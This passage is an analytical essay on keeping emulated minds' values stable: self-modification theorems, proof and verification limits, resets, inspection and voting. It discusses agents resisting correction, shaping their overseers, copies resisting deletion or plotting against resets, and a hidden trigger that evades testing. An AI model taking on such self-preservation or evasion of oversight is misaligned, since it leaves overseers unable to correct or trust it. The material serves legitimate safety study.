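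The table assumes very rapid growth. If B's resources doubled every four years and A's every five, A's share would take 63 years to fall from 90% to 50%, instead of the 63 weeks in the table. That might give governments enough time to pass a law.

### Countries that restrict emulations

A law against organisations like B would bind only the country that passed it. Shulman expects rules against superorganisms, groups of copies that accept deletion for shared aims, to put a country at a disadvantage in international competition. His argument applies to any rule that forbids a large gain in productivity. If economies doubled every few weeks, a country that allowed what others banned could soon have most of the world's economic and military power. Other countries might drop their bans to avoid this. If they didn't, the permissive country might spread its values as it grew, by force if necessary,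 and with a large enough lead it could disarm the others.

Shulman also describes how a population's values could affect a war. In his example, two powers each have weapons that would completely destroy the other in a first strike, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. People who care about their own survival would consider attacking a disaster, because each would face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism would regard the same losses as no worse than the deletions it carries out every day. If its population could double every four weeks, it would recover in about 13 weeks. A hardware block would preserve the ordinary fear of death, along with other human values, so a country that required one would be easier to threaten.

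The argument is weaker for rules that people give up little by following. Governments have kept their bans on cloning people, for example, but a cloned baby would give an army or a company no advantage for twenty years. People might also give up little by keeping a hardware block at first, but not once researchers had found many profitable edits.

A treaty could remove the advantage of being permissive if each side could check on the other. Shulman suggests joint inspection teams of emulated people from every member country, in which any inspector could alert the world independently. He thinks such agreements could eventually bind rival powers into a single global authority. But the parties would have to negotiate the treaty before one of them pulled far ahead, and they would have little time if economies were doubling every few weeks.

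### Who could enforce the limits

Shulman thinks rules about emulations might be hard to enforce without emulated police, even within one country. A government could make enough copies of a trusted officer to assign one to every resident. He points out that the same police could uphold a liberal democratic constitution or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

Dearnaley doubts that any human police force would be enough, because existing police solve very few crimes less serious than murder, even though the offenders have only ordinary abilities. He argues that people with IQs more than two or three times those of others in their society would take massive advantage of them. The only practical remedy he sees is a legal system run by an aligned AI at least twice as smart as the smartest upload. His numbers are imprecise, because an IQ score ranks someone against the human population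 and nobody has defined a score of 1,000.

A defender of the hardware block could reply that it would make the authority's job much easier. If the block held, no emulated person could enhance herself far beyond the human range, and emulated police could run as fast as the people they supervised. That would be true of most of the population, but the authority would also have to deal with anyone who had escaped and could enhance themselves freely. If an escaped copy and its descendants doubled every four weeks, there would be about a million of them after 80 weeks. Ordinary inspectors might well catch the first copy while it was running on one stolen machine, but they would have much less chance against a million enhanced copies.

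An emulated person might also persuade whoever has the authority to release her. A participant in *unchangeable code possible* observes that if there is any process for changing the code, a clever enough mind only has to convince the humans who control it. Dearnaley worries about superhuman powers of persuasion for similar reasons. A committee that could correct the builders' mistakes would face this kind of pressure for as long as it existed.

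If Dearnaley is right, enforcing the hardware block would require an aligned AI, which makes the proposal much less appealing as a way to get safe, powerful minds before anyone can align AI. An aligned AI could protect biological people directly, and the block would only save it some work. The AI would also have to keep improving to stay ahead of the cleverest escapees, and keep its own values through every improvement.

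## Whether stable values can be guaranteed through long self-modification

An AI that supervised emulated people would have to keep its values while it improved itself, and so would any emulated person whom the hardware allowed to edit her own mind. Some researchers expect a sufficiently rational mind to do this without being forced. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to protect that goal from change. An agent that wants to cure malaria will expect less progress if its future self wants something else, so it will refuse to change its goal. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) lists protecting its goals as one of four subgoals that Omohundro expected in any efficient goal-directed system, along with becoming more efficient, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

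If Omohundro is right, perfectly rational emulated people would hardly need a hardware block against deliberate edits, because someone who cared about humanity would refuse any edit she expected to stop her caring. Researchers have since found that this argument holds only under demanding conditions.

### Three ways to judge an edit

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned Omohundro's argument into theorems in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each step, their agent acts in the world and chooses its policy for the next step. A policy is a rule that picks an action given everything that has happened so far. The agent can replace its policy directly, or it can replace its utility function, which scores what has happened from 0 to 1, and then act according to the new one. It can make any such change at any time. It discounts later scores by multiplying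 a score *k* steps ahead by γ^*k*, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

Everitt and colleagues define three value functions, which are ways for the agent to calculate the value *Q* of an action:

hedonistic: *Q* = E[*u*ₜ₊₁ + γ*V*(π)]

ignorant: *Q* = E[*u*ₜ + γ*V*(π)]

realistic: *Q* = E[*u*ₜ + γ*V*(πₜ₊₁)]

Here E is the expected value, *u*ₜ is the agent's present utility function, *u*ₜ₊₁ is the one it would have after the action, and *V* is the value of everything that follows. A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment. An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy π will keep choosing its actions even if it modifies itself. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts that the modified policy πₜ₊₁ will choose its later actions.

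Their example is an intelligent program that plays chess by typing its moves and receives a reward for playing well. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose γ is 0.9, so the highest possible total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The program's expected reward is 0.6 per step if it keeps trying to win and 0.1 per step once it stops trying. With these invented figures, the three value functions give the following totals.

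| Value function | Keep the goal | Type the command |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic program types the command because it would then give everything a perfect score. The ignorant program expects to keep playing well either way, so it is indifferent and might type the command by accident. The realistic program expects 0.6 from the current move and only 0.9 from all later moves. It leaves its utility function alone because it still aims to win.

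Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by its original utility function. Adopting a policy that would do worse after even one possible observation would lower the agent's expected total utility, so an agent acting optimally would not adopt it. The next version of the agent must therefore act optimally too, and the same reasoning applies to every later version.

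Sotala's imaginary woman edits herself into permanent bliss because she looks only one edit ahead. A realistic agent in her position would predict that the first edit would lead to all the others, judge the whole sequence by its original distaste for permanent bliss, and refuse to begin.

The theorem has limits that matter for emulated people. It covers changes to the agent but not to what the agent perceives, so the chess program might still tamper with the board display until it showed a win. The emulated accountant whose software hides her friends' bad news does something similar. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each edit will do to it. Emulated people who found their edits by trial and error often would not know this.

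A realistic agent will also resist its designers' attempts to correct it if they gave it the wrong utility function. If they meant it to learn its values gradually, it will prefer to become an agent that has stopped learning. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that such an agent has a reason to shape the people who specify and enforce its goals, just as it would shape any other part of its environment. An emulated person with an error in her scan might therefore defend the error and try to win over any committee that had the power to repair it.

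*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) takes the opposite approach and looks for goals that give an agent no reason to resist updates. It calls a goal "recursively corrigible" if any agents it encourages its owner to build would also accept updates. Builders could fix an early mistake in a mind with such goals, but its values would be only as stable as those of whoever sent the updates.

### Whether giving up a goal is irrational

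Some philosophers reject Omohundro's argument altogether. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that an agent can abandon a goal without failing to pursue any goal it has. In a LessWrong thread of the same title, one of the paper's authors gives the example of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons the goal on Monday night, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. That is the first time she fails to do what the goal required, and by then she no longer has the goal.

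A critic in the thread replies with a different example. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal and never finish. The critic argues that deciding not to press it is irrational, because at that moment she still wants the wall to be blue and is refusing to do something necessary to make it blue.

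The critic is right about anyone who wants the wall to be blue, rather than wanting only that her goals, whatever they are, be met. Most human concern for others seems to be like Marian's. A father who wants his daughter to be safe would not accept a pill that stopped him minding but left her in danger. The author replies that a superintelligence might not care about its goals in this way, which is a good reason for caution about alien minds but a weaker one for copies of human brains. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* supports a modest version of Omohundro's claim. It uses decision theory to show that instrumental rationality creates a bias towards preserving desires, even randomly chosen ones, though this is much weaker than a guarantee.

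### Small mistakes that grow

The theorem of Everitt and colleagues applies to an agent that always takes the best action available. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if the agent is slightly imperfect. They kept the same model and considered four kinds of error:

- The agent may choose actions whose expected value is up to ε below the best.
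- Its utility function may differ from the correct one by up to ε.
- Its predictions of what it will observe next may be wrong by up to ε.
- It may discount the future more heavily than it should.

They measured harm at a given time by the value the agent would fail to obtain from then on. The table gives their bounds for the first three errors, with their values at γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01. The greatest possible loss in that case is 100.

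| Error | Bound on the loss at step *t* | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly bad choices | ε/γ^(*t*−1), up to 1/(1−γ) | 0.01 at first, 100 after 917 steps |
| Slightly wrong utility function | 2ε/(1−γ) | 2 at every step |
| Slightly wrong predictions | 2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε)) | 99.5 at every step |

Wrong predictions, a wrong utility function and too much discounting can each cause large losses from the start, but the possible loss does not grow with time. An agent with any of these faults still chooses perfectly given its own beliefs and preferences, so it preserves its faults without adding to them.

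Because of discounting, a slightly bad choice by an agent that can modify itself can lead to a large loss later. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a loss of 100 that begins 917 steps from now counts as only 0.01 today, since 0.99⁹¹⁷ is about 0.0001. An agent that can make errors worth 0.01 might therefore appoint a successor that behaves perfectly for 917 steps and terribly afterwards. The people alive at that point would bear the full loss of 100. An agent that could not modify itself, and whose choices always stayed within ε of the best, would never lose more than ε from any point onwards.

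Making the agent's errors 10,000 times smaller would only double the time to the worst case, to about 1,830 steps. More patience would help more: with the original ε of 0.01 and a γ of 0.999, the bound would take about 11,500 steps to reach its maximum. If each step took one subjective year, an emulated person running at 1,000 times human speed would go through 917 steps in 11 calendar months.

Tětek and colleagues conclude that "value drift can happen even if the error is bounded at every step". Their bounds describe the worst case, in which the agent can change anything about itself at any time and no human operator ever corrects it. They also treat every error up to ε as equally possible, although large errors might be rare. The result shows that being nearly rational does not guarantee stability, but it does not estimate how fast a typical mind would drift. The same reasoning would keep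 the loss below ε throughout if the agent had a fixed lifespan and did not discount at all, a case Tětek and colleagues suggest studying in future work.

Self-modification can also weaken a mind's ability to notice its mistakes. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) treats an agent as a learner that can edit what it can represent, how it updates, and which edits it accepts. Some edits improve its performance now but leave it less able to learn from later correction. For example, an emulated manager might make criticism hurt less so that she could work more calmly. Her results might improve for a year, but when she began to treat people badly, her colleagues' objections would no longer change her mind.

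### Proving that a successor is safe

A more ambitious plan would let an agent modify itself only after proving mathematically that the change was safe. If each proof were valid, small errors would not accumulate over successive changes. But an agent that relies on proofs has trouble approving a successor that relies on the same kind of proofs.

Let *T* be the formal system, a set of axioms and rules, in which the agent writes its proofs. The successor will meet situations that the agent cannot foresee, so the agent cannot check each of the successor's actions in advance. It needs a general assurance that if *T* proves an action safe, then the action is safe. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 blocks this. For any statement *P*, if *T* can prove "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true", then *T* can already prove *P*. The argument runs as follows:

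1. Using a method of Gödel's, write a sentence *S* that means "if *T* proves *S*, then *P* is true".
2. Suppose *T* proves *S*. Then *T* can also prove that it proves *S*, and from these two facts it can prove *P*.
3. *T* is strong enough to express that reasoning, so it proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *T* proves *P*".
4. By assumption, *T* also proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true". Together these give "if *T* proves *S*, then *P* is true", which is *S* itself.
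5. So *T* does prove *S*, and by step 2 it proves *P*.

If the agent's proof system *T* could prove that all its own proofs were reliable, it could prove every statement, including "0 = 1" and "this poison is safe to drink". The agent can safely approve a successor that uses a weaker system, because *T* can prove that some weaker systems are reliable. That successor can then approve only a successor with a still weaker system, and so on. If the agent had built *T* by stacking 100 such systems, it could approve a line of about 100 descendants before no weaker system in the stack was left. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) discusses this "Löbian obstacle", which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013.

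Researchers have found several partial ways around it. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) mentions two ways to construct an infinite sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. It also suggests letting the second agent think but not act, so that the original agent keeps control of what they do. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its own code it may rewrite. A read-only emulator imposes a similar restriction, though an emulated person's judgement is in her brain state, not in the emulator.

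Another approach is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that the standard logics of knowledge and belief lead to contradiction once an agent can reason about sentences such as *S*, and offers two logics that avoid the problem. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) studies a simpler case, where a program that accepts provably safe successors cannot prove that it is safe itself. The paper then adjusts the program so that it can trust itself.

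Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, replace proofs with probabilities, because Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They say a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance. Demski and colleagues sketch a proof that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

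The proof needs strong assumptions. Any reward or punishment must depend on what the agent does, not on how it thinks. Each modification may change only one of the agent's responses. The agent must also estimate the value of its best future choice to be at least as high as it would if it had already worked that choice out. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. An informal note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes this assumption. It finds that an error in the estimate carries over into the result without growing, so the agent would be fully stable only if it learned to estimate ever more accurately.

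*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that even an agent with perfect logic has to start from assumed probabilities, including the probability that its own memory is reliable. Because these probabilities are arbitrary, the agent's proofs about its environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations. A proof that an edit will never lead an emulated woman to neglect her children would depend on assumptions about the children, her city and everyone else who might influence her.

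### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953, concerns what programs do rather than how they are written. If some programs have a given behavioral property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether the program has it. The theorem does not rule out a check that works on some minds, although it can seem to rule out all checks.

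Suppose, for example, that an algorithm could always determine whether a program would ever send a threat. For any program *M*, we could write a second program that runs *M* with its output switched off and sends a threat if *M* finishes. Applying the algorithm to this second program would determine whether *M* finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program, so the threat-detecting algorithm cannot exist.

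Rice's theorem rules out a perfect safety test for all possible minds, but a hardware block does not need one. Someone may still be able to prove that a particular program is safe, so a cautious checker could accept only programs with a valid proof and reject all others, including many safe ones. The theorem also does not apply to facts about stored data. A gate can always determine whether a brain state is within 10% of the reference copy by calculating the difference.

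Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to a computer with a fixed amount of memory, because such a computer has a finite number of possible states and someone could in principle examine them all. But if each of 100 trillion connections took up one byte, the number of possible brain states would have about 240 trillion digits. That is too many to check, so no one could verify an emulated person's future behaviour this way, whether or not the theorem applied.

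### Tiny risks over many changes

A practical checker will probably make mistakes, so its designers need to know how the risk adds up. Let *p*ₖ be the chance that the *k*-th change destroys the person's original values. If the failures are independent and nobody repairs them, the chance that her values survive *n* changes is

(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

If each change an emulated person makes to herself carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of losing her values, her chance of still having them after 10,000 changes is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. At one change per subjective day and 1,000 times human speed, she would reach that point in ten calendar days. After 100,000 changes, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. Any constant risk per change, however small, brings the chance arbitrarily close to zero after enough changes.

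The chance of survival can stay high indefinitely if each change is safer than the one before. Suppose the risk at the *k*-th change is 0.01/*k*², so that it is 1% for the first change, 0.25% for the second and 0.01% for the tenth. Over infinitely many changes, the risks add up to 0.01 × π²/6, or about 1.6%, so the chance of survival never falls below 98%. The table compares this with a constant risk and with a risk of 0.01/*k*, which shrinks more slowly.

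| Number of changes | Risk of 1 in 10,000 each time | Risk of 0.01/*k* | Risk of 0.01/*k*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.0% | 94.9% | 98.4% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 90.7% | 98.4% |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero | 86.6% | 98.4% |

Under the 0.01/*k* rule, the risks add up to infinity, so the chance of survival approaches zero. But it would take around 10³⁰ changes to fall to 50%, and few people would need to plan that far ahead.

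Specifying a shrinking risk is much easier than achieving one. Under the 0.01/*k*² rule, the 10,000th change must carry a risk of no more than 1 in 10 billion. Researchers would need about 30 billion trials without a failure to be 95% confident of that from testing alone. They would have to rely on proof instead, or allow changes less and less often.

The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, which biases it towards pessimism. Suppose a block uses one unchanging checker whose design has a 99% chance of being sound. A sound checker approves no harmful change, however many changes the person makes, so her values have a 99% chance of surviving forever, apart from hardware failures. This is a good argument for fixing the checker in hardware, because a mind that kept rewriting its own checker would run a new risk each time. But a flaw in the design would affect every emulated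 person who depends on it.

In a preprint about AI, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) examines how much improvement a system must give up to keep its risk low. He considers a gate that must accept or reject each change a system proposes to itself. The gate's chances of accepting a harmful change should add up to a finite total, as they do under the 0.01/*k*² rule. Its chances of accepting a good change should add up to infinity, since otherwise the system would eventually stop improving.

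Scrivens proves that a gate judging changes by their measurable features usually cannot meet both conditions. Good and harmful changes overlap on those features, so a stricter gate also rejects more good changes. If δ is the chance of accepting a harmful change, the chance of accepting a good one is at most *C*δ^β, where *C* and β are constants and β is less than 1. When δ shrinks by a rule such as 0.01/*k*², the chances of accepting harmful changes and the chances of accepting good ones both add up to finite totals. Some rules under which δ shrinks more slowly are exceptions, but over any realistic number of changes the gate still accepts very few.

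His main example has a million proposed changes and allows a total risk of 1, or one in a million per change. It places the average good change one standard deviation from the average harmful one. Even the best possible gate of this kind would then accept only about 87 good changes out of a million. By the same formula, a gate that kept the risk at 1 in 10,000 per change would accept about 33 good changes out of 10,000. With this second gate, an emulated person would lose nearly all the benefits of editing. If every proposal were harmful, she would still have only a 37% chance of keeping her values after 10,000 of them.

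A gate that requires proof can do far better. In the same example, a verifier would accept about 500,000 changes, none of them harmful. The simplest verifier uses two numbers. The safety margin *m* is the distance between the system's behaviour and the nearest unsafe behaviour. *L* is the most that behaviour can change for each unit of change in the system's parameters. The verifier accepts any version whose parameters are within *m*/*L* of those of a version already known to be safe, since a change of that size cannot use up the margin.

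This is essentially a total limit on the distance from a reference copy, with *L* in the role of *K*, the most that an emulated person's values can change for each unit of change in her brain. It shows that a total limit can give a real guarantee if *K* is known and small enough. Scrivens tested his verifier on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by allowing changes to 147,456 adjustable numbers. It accepted 35% of the good changes and no harmful ones, but this relied on an estimate of *L*. Without that estimate, he could prove the guarantee only when at most 17,408 numbers could change. A brain has several billion times that many connections.

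### Minds without a utility function

All these results concern idealised agents or computer programs, and some do not carry over to human minds, mainly because of how they treat learning. Everitt and colleagues define a policy as the agent's response to every possible history, so an agent that learns is still following the same policy. An emulated person who never edited herself would therefore count as unmodified, even if years of listening to one preacher had changed her values completely. The theorem protects an agent's utility function only from the agent's own deliberate edits, but a person has no separate utility function, and ordinary experience can rewrite whatever she has in its place.

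People are also inconsistent in how they judge edits. Parfit's young Russian reasons like a realistic agent when he signs away his future estates, because he judges his later life by the ideals he has now. Someone who takes a drug to stop minding her failures reasons more like a hedonistic agent. The same person may reason both ways in one week. An emulated woman could refuse a thousand harmful edits on good days and accept one on a bad day. The constant-risk calculation would then describe her better than any of the theorems.

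Human goals are somewhat stable on their own. In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly review evidence that people stick to goals they have chosen, even when this looks irrational. They argue that stubbornness helps people use mental effort efficiently, avoid distraction, and stay motivated when rewards are far off. An accurate emulation would inherit this stubbornness. But it applies to goals like finishing a project, which are different from ultimate values, and someone editing the emulation to make it a more flexible worker could weaken the underlying mechanism.

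Most people would not want perfect stability. A woman may hope to become less jealous, or suspect that she is wrong about how to treat animals and want to find out. An agent that only maximises a fixed utility function never has such wishes. A guarantee that respected them would have to allow changes that come from honest reflection and prevent those that come from pressure or a badly chosen edit. That is much harder to express mathematically than "the utility function stays the same".

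If the emulated person draws this distinction herself, she could also change how she draws it. *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (2026) considers a system that can edit its own evaluators and the tests it uses to recognise its later states as continuations of itself. Such a system has no unconditional standard of identity, because each modification can change the standard for the next. An emulated woman might believe that she would no longer be herself if she stopped loving her brother, edit that belief, and then stop loving him without noticing any break.

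A reference copy in hardware that an emulated person could not rewrite would give her a fixed standard. To guarantee that her values stay stable, the designers would also need to know *K*, which nobody has measured for any human brain.

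## Resets, copies and inspection as other ways to keep values stable

Designers who cannot measure an emulated person's values could still limit how long she runs. A reset replaces a running emulation with a copy of an earlier saved state, and if the operator does this often enough, no copy has time to change much. Other proposals are to keep the original copy for consultation on hard cases, or to have several copies check each other's decisions. None of these methods needs a hardware block, but all of them rely on whoever operates the computers.

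### Replacing people before they drift

An operator following the scheme that Shulman describes would:

1. save the state of a promising emulated person;
2. start many copies from that state, put them through psychological tests and staged situations, and watch their emulation software directly;
3. if their motives look trustworthy, start fresh copies from the same saved state and give them work;
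4. delete each copy after a limited time and start another in her place.

The tests can be unusually thorough because every copy begins in the same state. A tester can offer one copy a bribe, then offer a larger bribe to another copy who knows nothing about the first offer. The copies who go to work afterwards don't remember the tests.

If steady pressure moves a person's values by a distance *d* in each subjective year, they move about *d*/52 in a week. (If the yearly drift is instead the sum of random weekly moves, the typical weekly figure is nearer *d*/7.) With weekly resets, each replacement starts again from zero, so the drift by the end of a week is no larger after a thousand years than after the first week. Without resets, the same steady pressure would move her values by 1,000*d* over that time. Resets therefore limit total drift without anyone having to calculate a distance.

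Shulman imagines a government using resets for its emulated army, civil service and police. Resets might also make countries more willing to admit the joint inspection teams he suggests. A country would worry about what else the inspectors might learn, but they would have little chance to pass on military secrets if they could send only short, public messages and were regularly returned to their saved states.

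The scheme needs people who accept deletion. A copy who regards deletion as death has a strong reason to escape, bargain or sabotage the system. That reason is most urgent at the end of her run, when her values have had the most time to change. Shulman argues that why a person accepts deletion doesn't matter much. She may agree with Parfit that psychological connections are what matter in survival, and that a copy made last night has nearly all of hers. Or she may think of herself as a soldier, since someone willing to die for her country once might be willing to do it a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments.

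Resets can hold values steady for a very long time, but only if those values include an unusual attitude to one's own death, which most people do not have. Shulman suggests shaping the character of early emulations through careful selection, testing and cultivation, before competition can make their values inhuman. He hopes that superorganisms formed from these emulations could then create a global authority with more human influence than one that emerged later.

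### Hanson's reply

Hanson (2011), in *Shulman On Superorgs*, doubts that superorganisms would come to dominate. He observes that evolution and human organisations both achieve a lot of value sharing on small scales but much less on large ones. For example, the parts of one brain share values more closely than the members of a species do, and a firm's employees share values more closely than a nation's citizens do. He also argues that sharing values is different from coordinating. Two copies of a surgeon can both want the patient to live and still get in each other's way.

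Hanson suspects that Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small file, which takes very few resources to store in every part of a large system. But values may be hard to separate from the rest of a mind, and parts that adapt to different circumstances may develop different values. Finding and removing those differences could take a lot of resources. Resets avoid this difficulty because they return the whole mind to an earlier state, values included, but they also erase everything the worker has learned since then.

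Hanson's more specific criticism is that, because of that loss, using brief copies of a single mind would greatly reduce innovation. Copies that spend years in different jobs each become good at their own, and there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind with all their skills. If a specialist scores 100 at her own job and the best all-rounder scores 75 at every job, a firm that allowed only brief copies of the all-rounder would give up a quarter of its output.

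He also expects a tradeoff with loyalty. Genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped people to work in strongly loyal teams, so making them even more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the benefits that Shulman attributes to superorganisms. Before being copied, an emulated person could agree that her copy would start with certain resources and that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its computer. Competition would favour people who accepted such terms peacefully, which requires much less than devotion to a group. A society of emulations would need property law anyway to stop people stealing from or enslaving other people's copies, and applying the same law among copies of one person would add little expense.

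He accepts that copies of one intensely trained worker might do all jobs of a certain kind, and that these copies would find it easier to agree on values. But he sees no reason for this to spread to a whole civilisation.

His historical argument is weaker than his argument about innovation. No army or church has ever been able to restore its members to their state on the day they joined, so the failure of large organisations to share values is little evidence about one that could. A forum commenter who read the exchange similarly expected value sharing by copying to be a major breakthrough. But Hanson's argument about lost skills applies to any use of resets. Even if resets prevented drift, the people who used them would lose skills. A project that wanted stable values for their own sake could accept that loss if it had no close competitors. In a competitive economy, it would gradually lose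 its share to firms that let their workers go on learning.

### One scientist, one hour at a time

A 2011 forum post proposed finding one ethical and very clever scientist, nicknamed "Gandhi-Einstein", and running an emulation of him at very high speed with the mission of taking over the world for everyone's good. The operators would reset him to his initial state after each subjective hour. He could leave information for the next copy, but only as a virtual book or library.

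Operators could reset an emulated person after each hour he experiences, which is little time for a stable, thoughtful person's values to change. At 1,000 times human speed, each session would last 3.6 seconds and the operators would reset him 24,000 times a day.

This adds the library to Shulman's scheme. The library lets a chain of people with almost no memory work on one long project. Because the notes are only text, people can pass on a result without the altered connections of the person who found it.

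If each session's notes took one minute to read and every copy had to read the notes from all earlier sessions, the 61st copy would spend his whole hour reading. At 1,000 times human speed, that would happen less than four minutes after the project began. Summaries and a good index would help, but each copy would have to trust an earlier one's decision about what to leave out. Another suggestion was to lengthen each session to a subjective week of 40 working hours. The chain could then do 40 times as much work before the same problem arose, but each copy would have more time to change.

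The notes could also carry drift from one copy to the next. A copy who came to resent the resets could write down the beginning of a plan to stop them, and later copies could continue it. A reset restores the scientist but not the world, and whether he accepts the next reset depends partly on what he reads about the world when he wakes. By the ten-thousandth session, the library would contain more than a year of arguments by copies who had each read the earlier ones. Each new copy would judge the arguments by his original values, which is a safeguard, but he would have at most an hour to find the mistake in a case that took thousands of hours to build. Resets limit the scientist's total change, but the library is limited only in how much it changes each session, so its changes can add up.

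One commenter pointed out that even Gandhi might not like being reset, and a participant who worried about the morality of resetting compared it to mass murder. Another suggestion was to choose someone enlightened in the Buddhist sense, who would already regard the ordinary idea of a lasting self as confused. Others worried that an isolated scientist would be a poor researcher, because good ideas come from several points of view, and proposed resetting a small community together.

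### Storing a mind without errors

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) use resets as part of a larger argument about lock-in, where particular values or institutions persist for a very long time and nobody can readily change them. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to preserve detailed values perfectly, and to build institutions that pursued those values for at least millions of years and plausibly trillions.

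Most of *AGI and Lock-in* is about newly designed AI systems, which Finnveden and colleagues expect to arrive before emulations. They say that emulations would transfer human goals in great detail, but that copies of one person could come into conflict because each would care about her own happiness, and that human values drift more than they need to.

Small faults, such as a stray particle flipping one bit of memory, would slowly corrupt any saved mind. The simplest protection is to store several copies of each bit and regularly correct any that disagree with the majority. If each bit has a 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of flipping in a day, roughly in line with one estimate for ordinary computer memory, and a saved brain takes up one byte for each of 100 trillion connections, a single copy would suffer about 12,000 errors a day. With three copies of every bit, corrected daily, about 200,000 errors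 would go uncorrected in a billion years. With five copies, there would be only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of even one in that time.

These figures assume that faults are independent, which is reasonable for stray particles but not for an earthquake. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore keep the data in many distant places and replace any lost store. Then only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy all the data.

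Computers can protect a running program in a similar way, by carrying out each part of a calculation on several machines and using the most common answer in the next part. A calculation of *w* steps then takes on the order of *w* log *w* steps, which is practical even for very long calculations.

Error correction keeps a stored mind exactly as it was, but it does not stop a running mind from changing as it learns.

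### Consulting the original

Finnveden and colleagues propose storing an institution's goals as one or more minds. When a hard case comes up, operators start a stored mind from its saved state and ask it to judge. Because the mind has not run since it was saved, only the information needed for the case can change its values.

The information given to a reference copy could still mislead it. The proposed remedy is to start many copies and brief them differently. Suppose a city has stored a copy of one of its founding judges, and centuries later must decide whether two people who have merged their minds may keep two votes. Operators start six copies of her. Some hear the case for two votes first, and others hear the case against first. Some read a short summary, while others spend a month studying how merging works. The copies then compare their conclusions and may recommend better ways to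 brief the next six.

Finnveden and colleagues describe three signs that new information has changed a mind's values and not merely its beliefs:

- The informed copy wants something that plainly contradicts what the original said it wanted.
- An uninformed copy hears a faithful summary of the informed copy's reasoning and is sure that it breaks a rule she never wanted broken.
- The copies' verdicts depend on something they themselves consider irrelevant, such as the order in which they heard the arguments.

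They add that a summary can easily make a good decision sound terrible, so the uninformed copy should object only when she is very sure.

If a question keeps producing disagreement, the institution can choose an option that is imperfect but certainly not disastrous. It can also train simple AI systems to recognise a troublesome argument and keep everyone away from it. An institution that feared drift enough could stop philosophy altogether, and then technology. A mind protected this way might keep a mistaken belief forever because nobody was allowed to examine it.

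The institution's daily work would still need people who learn. Finnveden and colleagues propose resetting workers often if their jobs allow it. Workers who need long experience would have supervisors who spend much less time on the subject, so the supervisors' values would have less chance to drift. For example, a researcher might think about a problem for years, but copies acting as supervisors would approve each new design before anyone built it.

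Inspectors would also keep testing the workers. With unlimited copies of an emulated person, they could put her through thousands of conversations, each with a different partner. They could try stress, drugs and direct changes to her simulated brain chemistry, or leave one copy in a strange environment for years to see how she changed. Software trained on her neural activity could look for signs of lying. Finnveden and colleagues think this would give an excellent understanding of a person's goals, but they acknowledge that treating human minds this way would raise severe ethical problems.

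Even these tests could miss a mind that behaved badly only in a situation the inspectors could not stage. For example, a disloyal worker could behave perfectly until someone showed her the two huge prime factors of a particular published number. Whoever chose the primes could easily multiply them to get that number, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them from it, so the inspectors could not test her response. Finnveden and colleagues suggest watching her closely whenever she meets something unprecedented, and examining her thoughts directly for such a plan.

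### When a majority vote helps

Voting can remove random drift. Suppose that an institution asks three copies for a decision, and that each independently has a 1% chance of having been corrupted since it started. The chance that at least two of the three are corrupted is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03%. Over 10,000 such votes, the institution should expect about three corrupt majorities. Since it uses fresh copies each time, the next vote starts clean, unless a corrupt majority used its one decision to replace the saved original or change the voting rules. This is a great advantage over a person who edits herself, because any values she loses may be gone for good.

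The table shows what happens with other numbers. A corrupted copy here means one that votes for the wrong option.

| Chance that each copy is corrupted | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | practically zero | practically zero |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.03% | practically zero |
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |

In the last row, voting makes matters worse. If a clever but mistaken argument persuades six copies in ten, adding more copies makes the wrong verdict nearly certain.

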